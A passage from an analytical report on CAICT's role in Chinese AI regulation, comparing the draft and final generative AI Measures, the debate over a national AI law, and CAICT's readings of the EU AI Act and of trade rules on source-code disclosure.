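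| Training data | Providers must be able to guarantee its truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity | Providers must take effective measures to improve these qualities |
| Output | Must be true and accurate | Providers must take effective measures to improve accuracy and reliability |
| Prohibited output | Prevent a repeat within three months, for instance by retraining | Stop it, remove it, correct the model and report it, with no three-month deadline |
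| Security assessment and algorithm filing | All services to the public | Services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people |
| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan where no other law set a penalty | No fines of their own; other laws still apply |

The draft's training-data clause would have put almost every large model in breach, because no developer can guarantee that billions of web pages are true. The July text requires effort rather than a guarantee, and a company can demonstrate effort by showing how it selected and cleaned its data.

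CAICT could have advised MIIT, its ministry, on this revision. The CAC issued the draft alone, but MIIT was one of the seven bodies that issued the final text, and CAICT could have contributed during the three months between the two. CAICT and the AI Research Institute both discuss China's generative AI rules in later reports, but neither claims to have helped draft them. CAICT's count of 129 documents dates from 2021, so it can't include these rules.

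The July version fits CAICT's general preference for rules that leave room for development, but this is weak evidence that CAICT influenced it, because AI companies and many legal scholars wanted the same thing. CAICT's detailed reports of 2024 and 2026 came too late to shape the Measures. Instead, the rules influenced those reports, in which CAICT tells companies to complete the assessment and filing that regulators already require. By November 2024, according to the AI Research Institute, 252 generative AI products had completed the filing and another 57 had registered.

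It is also unclear whether CAICT influenced the rules on AI companions. A recent CAC draft would require providers to assess users' emotional dependence and intervene when it becomes extreme. CAICT gave very similar advice in a January 2026 report, but the same report mentions the draft. CAICT may have helped with the draft, learned from it, or responded to the same lawsuits and news stories.

Public commentary by CAICT staff needs similar caution. Chinese regulators often publish articles by outside experts to explain a new rule, and only some of these experts helped to write it. An article praising the Measures would therefore show only that its author supported them. Showing influence would take more direct evidence, such as a list of drafters that names CAICT staff, or a written comment from CAICT on a clause that the CAC then changed as CAICT had asked.

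### One AI law or many rules?

China has so far regulated AI mainly through separate rules for particular services, such as recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and chatbots. Some Chinese scholars want a single, overarching AI law. Ministry rules can impose only limited penalties, and most existing rules concern online information. A national law could also cover hiring systems or medical models, give one agency overall responsibility, and establish who pays when an AI system causes damage.

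The case for separate rules is that regulators can write and revise them faster. The CAC finalized its generative AI rules three months after releasing a draft, while a national law normally takes years and is hard to correct if the technology changes. A broad law could also impose the same paperwork on very different products. With separate rules, though, a company may have to satisfy several regulators whose requirements overlap.

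Two groups of scholars have written full drafts of an AI law, though neither was a government bill. A team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences released a model law in August 2023 that proposed a national AI regulator and a "negative list" of higher-risk activities for which developers would need a permit. In March 2024 a group led by scholars at the China University of Political Science and Law published another draft, with stricter duties for "critical" AI.

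CAICT's reports do not clearly favour either an AI law or a step-by-step approach. The 2021 white paper's call for more legislation would fit either. In 2024 the AI Research Institute wanted local governments to experiment first and provide lessons for national rules, and in 2026 CAICT described China's rules for particular technologies as "precise governance" (精准治理). Both positions lean towards the step-by-step approach, but neither is an argument against an eventual AI law, and they can't be taken as the view of the Policy and Economics Research Institute.

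The government has also taken a gradual approach. The State Council included an AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, then left it out of the plan for 2025. The legislature instead added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law, effective January 2026. CAICT's survey of Chinese law from that month lists separate measures on generative AI and content labelling, but no comprehensive AI law.

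CAICT does have contact with both sets of scholars. It thanks the China University of Political Science and Law and the Institute of Law at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, the institutions behind the two drafts, in its January 2026 safety report. Scholars from these institutions therefore helped CAICT with its report, but the acknowledgement does not show whether CAICT helped with their drafts.

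## How does the institute read the EU AI Act and other foreign and international rules?

The institute studies foreign AI laws mainly for their effect on trade. In its September 2025 report on digital trade rules, it explains how the EU AI Act can coexist with promises to let data cross borders, but it doesn't say whether China should copy the Act. CAICT covers foreign AI policy more broadly in its December 2023 Global Digital Governance white paper, which doesn't name the institute responsible for it. Both documents contain more description of foreign rules than judgment of them.

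### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and imposes detailed duties on high-risk ones, such as software that screens job applicants. Companies must disclose chatbots and deepfakes, and most other systems have no new duties. Developers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also test for severe risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. The bans took effect in February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models in August 2025. The high-risk duties were due in two stages, in August 2026 and August 2027, but an amendment in June 2026 postponed both, according to East China University of Political Science and Law's *欧盟《人工智能法》合规与风险防控研究报告* (2026). The European Commission had proposed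 postponing them to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

The institute considers how the Act fits with an agreement between the EU and Japan not to require a permit before data crosses the border. Suppose a Japanese company offers software that ranks job applicants, and a German employer uses it online, sending the applicants' data to Japan. The agreement rules out a permit for the data, but the Act requires the company to complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the legal requirements, before it sells the software in the EU. The institute points to a footnote in the agreement that resolves the conflict by letting governments require certification or assessment of commercial AI services. The EU can therefore keep an unassessed system off its market without breaking its commitment on data.

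The institute's summary of the Act is broadly correct but overstates the barrier to foreign providers. The institute writes that foreign providers of high-risk systems must pass an assessment and register the system before entering the market. Article 2 applies the same duties to European providers, and Article 43 lets the providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems, including hiring software, do the assessment themselves (see Ding Xiaodong's full translation of the Act, *欧盟《人工智能法》译文全文*, 2024).

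The institute's only comment on costs is that stricter AI rules may make compliance more expensive for small firms. It doesn't name the Act or give an estimate. It is more positive about the British approach. The UK's 2023 policy paper on AI favoured rules that don't single out particular technologies or burden companies too heavily. British trade agreements with Singapore and New Zealand now encourage the same neutrality between technologies, which the institute expects to help AI reach its potential.

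One of its recommendations does resemble part of the Act. After describing a lawsuit in which Reddit accused Anthropic of taking Reddit users' posts to train AI, the institute calls for trade rules that would make companies disclose where their training data comes from and what they use it for. The Act already requires a public summary of training data for general-purpose models. The institute doesn't make this connection, so the resemblance is weak evidence that it wants China to borrow from Europe.

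Chinese universities have published more direct guidance on the Act than the institute has. The East China University report helps Chinese companies work out whether the Act covers their products and which duties fall on providers, importers and users. Shanghai International Studies University's *欧盟人工智能监管体制研究报告* (2026) is more political. It describes the EU as using privacy and competition policy to restrain AI giants and wanting to spread its values abroad. The institute's trade report avoids such judgements.

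### The Global Digital Governance white papers

CAICT had published four annual editions of the white paper by December 2023. CAICT defines global digital governance as the process of making norms, rules, standards and enforcement mechanisms to solve the world's digital problems. *全球数字治理赤字*, an article from Fudan University, contrasts this with broader definitions that include cooperation for economic benefit. In practice, CAICT also covers such cooperation, with long passages on undersea cables, digital identity and aid for developing countries.

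AI became much more prominent over the series. In the 2021 edition it was one of four areas of rule-making, alongside data flows, digital service taxes and digital currencies, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAICT Global Digital Governance White Paper*. By 2023 it was one of three main issues, with connectivity and data governance. ChatGPT had appeared in between, and the 2023 chapter discusses warnings of human extinction, autonomous weapons and help with making pathogens. It also compares how seven governments or regional groups approach AI:

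| Government or group | CAICT's description in December 2023 |
|---|---|
| EU | One law across industries, with duties that rise with risk |
| United States | Cautious, flexible regulation that promotes innovation |
| United Kingdom | Common principles that existing regulators apply in their own fields |
| China | Small, quick and flexible rules, backed by technical standards |
| Singapore | Testing and certification with a government-backed toolkit, AI Verify |
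| India | A sudden turn from non-intervention towards active regulation |
| ASEAN (Southeast Asian states) | A planned non-binding guide, friendly to business |

CAICT doesn't rank these approaches. The closest it comes to praising the AI Act is to say that the EU was moving from soft ethical principles to comprehensive and workable legal regulation.

CAICT also misdescribes one of the Act's best-known provisions, saying that the EU strictly bans real-time remote biometric identification, such as live facial recognition. The ban in Article 5, reproduced in Delilegal's *欧盟《人工智能法案》(中、英对照)第1-33条* (2024), is much narrower. It prohibits police use in publicly accessible places, with exceptions for finding missing people and certain crime victims, preventing an imminent attack, and locating suspects in listed serious crimes. To use these exceptions, police normally need prior approval from a court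 or an independent authority. CAICT's description is closer to the European Parliament's June 2023 position than to the compromise negotiators reached that December.

Its account of the United States is more out of date. CAICT focused on President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which relied mostly on guidelines and standards but required developers of the most powerful systems to share their safety test results with the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The institute's trade report instead describes a United States that uses tariffs as leverage in negotiations. Indonesia, for instance, agreed to support a permanent ban on customs duties on electronic transmissions and to recognise American data protection as adequate. The institute says the tariffs have thrown global trade into turmoil, a harsher criticism than any it makes of a foreign AI law.

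### The UN, smaller groups and China's official positions

CAICT treats the UN as the main forum for digital governance. It lists 24 UN digital bodies and forums, 16 of which also include companies, experts and civil society groups. It values these participants' expertise but notes that large American companies, consultancies and trade associations are especially active in UN consultations. It also asks whether the UN can respond to new problems in time and coordinate its own agencies.

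CAICT hopes that digital governance will move away from "small circles" (小圈子) and become more equal and inclusive. It still reports in detail on what small groups of rich countries achieve, including the G7's principles and code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, and the body the G7 created to help data move between countries that trust each other's protections. It presents BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, which also have limited memberships, as ways to give developing countries a stronger voice.

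CAICT's language on digital governance is close to the government's. *China's Positions on Global Digital Governance* (2023), from the Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists "unbalanced development, inadequate rules and inequitable order" as the field's problems, and CAICT lists the same three. The ministry also accuses an unnamed country of politicising technology and trade.

CAICT adds trade figures that give a more mixed picture of relations with the United States than the ministry's general complaint does. China's share of American imports of information and communications technology goods fell from 53% in 2018 to 41% in 2022. But the United States remained China's second-largest export market for services in the same industry from 2018 to 2021, and trade between the two kept growing. The two economies were therefore separating more in goods than in services.

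The institute's trade report similarly supports official policy and adds detail. The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes AI as an "international public good" and calls for global solidarity. The institute shares the aim of spreading AI's benefits and says more about the obstacles, noting that the least developed countries score only a third as high as developed ones on readiness for AI. It also identifies the World Trade Organization (WTO) committee on technical barriers to trade as a practical forum where governments could challenge discriminatory AI standards.

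China's *全球人工智能治理倡议* ("Global AI Governance Initiative") of October 2023 says that anyone supplying AI to another country should respect its sovereignty and obey its laws. The institute approves of trade rules that leave room for national regulation, which fits this principle. But the EU and Singapore also want this room, so the position is not distinctively Chinese.

CAICT also takes part in joint international reports, where its own views are harder to identify. It is one of 15 institutions behind the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences' *Research Report on Global AI Governance* (2024), which credits the UN with a "major leading role". The World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based international organisation, hosts the text on its website and also published *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, which lists two CAICT contributors. CAICT had a larger part in the conference's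 *全球人工智能标准发展报告* ("global AI standards development report") of November 2025. Wei Kai of CAICT led that work with John Higgins of an international AI governance association, and the contributors included Huawei, the ITU and a European project that places a standards expert in China. The credits in these reports name CAICT but none of its institutes.

### When trade rules meet AI regulation

The institute's trade report is more convincing when it explains why AI services are hard to fit into existing trade agreements. Governments usually promise market access separately for each category of service. An AI service processes data like a computer service but also works over a network, like some telecoms services. A country may have opened one category to foreign companies and restricted the other, so how the service is classified can determine whether a foreign AI company has a right to enter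 the market.

Source code raises a harder problem. Software companies fear that a government will demand their code and pass it to local competitors, so some trade agreements forbid governments to require it as a condition of sale. But a regulator investigating whether a hiring system discriminates may have good reason to look at the code. The institute compares the rules in five agreements:

| Agreement | Source-code rule, according to the institute |
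|---|---|
| USMCA (United States, Mexico, Canada) | Strictly forbids required disclosure |
| CPTPP (a trans-Pacific trade pact) | Forbids it as a condition of market access, but only for mass-market software; exceptions include critical infrastructure and law enforcement |
| EU–Singapore digital trade agreement | Forbids it as a condition of market access; exceptions include commercial needs, open-source licences and law enforcement |
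| RCEP (an Asia-Pacific pact that includes China) | No rule |
| DEPA (a digital pact founded by Singapore, Chile and New Zealand) | No rule |

The first row is too simple. Article 19.16 of the USMCA lets a regulator or court obtain source code for a specific investigation or inspection, as long as it protects the code from unauthorised disclosure. A government in the pact could therefore inspect the hiring system's code after a complaint, but couldn't demand the code of every such system as a condition of sale.

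The AI Act takes a similar approach. Under Article 74, authorities can see the code of a high-risk system if they need it to check compliance and have found that other tests and documents are not enough. The institute adds that the EU's digital agreements with Singapore and South Korea state more clearly that measures to promote trustworthy AI can qualify for an exception. This makes a legal conflict less likely, though a company could still argue that a particular request went further than necessary.

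The regulator might not learn much even from full access to the code, because a modern AI model's behaviour depends heavily on its training data and its weights, the numbers it learns in training. The institute doesn't discuss whether a ban on demanding source code also protects the data and weights, though for AI this may matter more than protecting the code.

The United States has also changed its position. CAICT's 2023 white paper reports that the country stopped pressing at the WTO that October for a strict ban on required disclosure and for rules for free data flows, to give Congress room to regulate large technology companies. The institute's trade report still lists the United States among the advanced digital economies that want such a ban. It omits the reversal, even though the change supports the institute's argument that governments now want more freedom to regulate.

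Trade provisions written specifically for AI, which the institute finds in 17 agreements, are much weaker. Most ask governments to "endeavour" to follow principles such as transparency and fairness, and they have no compliance reviews or dispute settlement. Governments also use memoranda and joint statements, because treaties take too long to negotiate and ratify. In April 2024, for example, Britain and the United States agreed to develop common safety tests and try them jointly on at least one publicly accessible model. Other provisions borrow from international bodies. Britain and New Zealand, for example, refer to OECD guidelines.

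The institute considers this softness useful because countries can record what they agree on now and add firmer duties later. That is reasonable for a technology that changes quickly. But a government can ignore a soft provision without legal consequences, so the 17 agreements with AI provisions have not necessarily all changed how countries regulate AI.

### What the counts of agreements can show

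The same caution applies to the report's larger totals. The institute counts 138 free trade agreements with digital provisions as of September 2025, or 37% of all free trade agreements. Its separate count of digital trade agreements with provisions on cooperation adds up to 183, with 109 between regions, 33 within Asia, 27 within the Americas, 13 within Europe and one within Africa. The total for one kind of digital provision is higher than the total for all kinds. The second count may include agreements that are not free trade agreements or are no longer in force, but the institute doesn't explain the difference.

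It then compares 15 countries by how far they lead international rule-making and how active they are in domestic digital policy. The United States, Britain and Japan lead on both. The institute discusses China with this group because China has an active domestic policy and "considerable potential", although it has signed only an average number of digital trade agreements. Canada and Australia come next. The institute calls India "passive" because it has signed only three agreements despite its large digital services trade, and calls Malaysia and Vietnam "followers".

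The choice of countries is confusing. The institute says it selected them from the members of the CPTPP and RCEP, but the United States and India belong to neither. The comparison also omits the EU, even though the AI Act is among the most influential digital laws in the world. The institute does cover the EU's strategy in a separate section.

The main finding may also be partly circular. The institute says that a country's lead in rule-making is related to its digital trade, its domestic policy activity and the number of agreements it has signed. It then finds that the lead generally matches policy activity. If the institute used policy activity to judge the lead, some of this match would follow from the method itself, and the report gives no formula or weights that would show whether it did. A simple count of policies can also give a minor guideline as much weight as a major law.

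The number of agreements also does not show who wrote the rules, how strict they are or whether governments obey them. The institute's comparison classes Vietnam as a "follower", but Vietnam has accepted a ban on demanding source code as a member of the CPTPP. China has not accepted such a ban through RCEP. It has applied to join the CPTPP. Membership would add only one agreement to its total, but it would limit when Chinese regulators could demand the code of foreign mass-market software.
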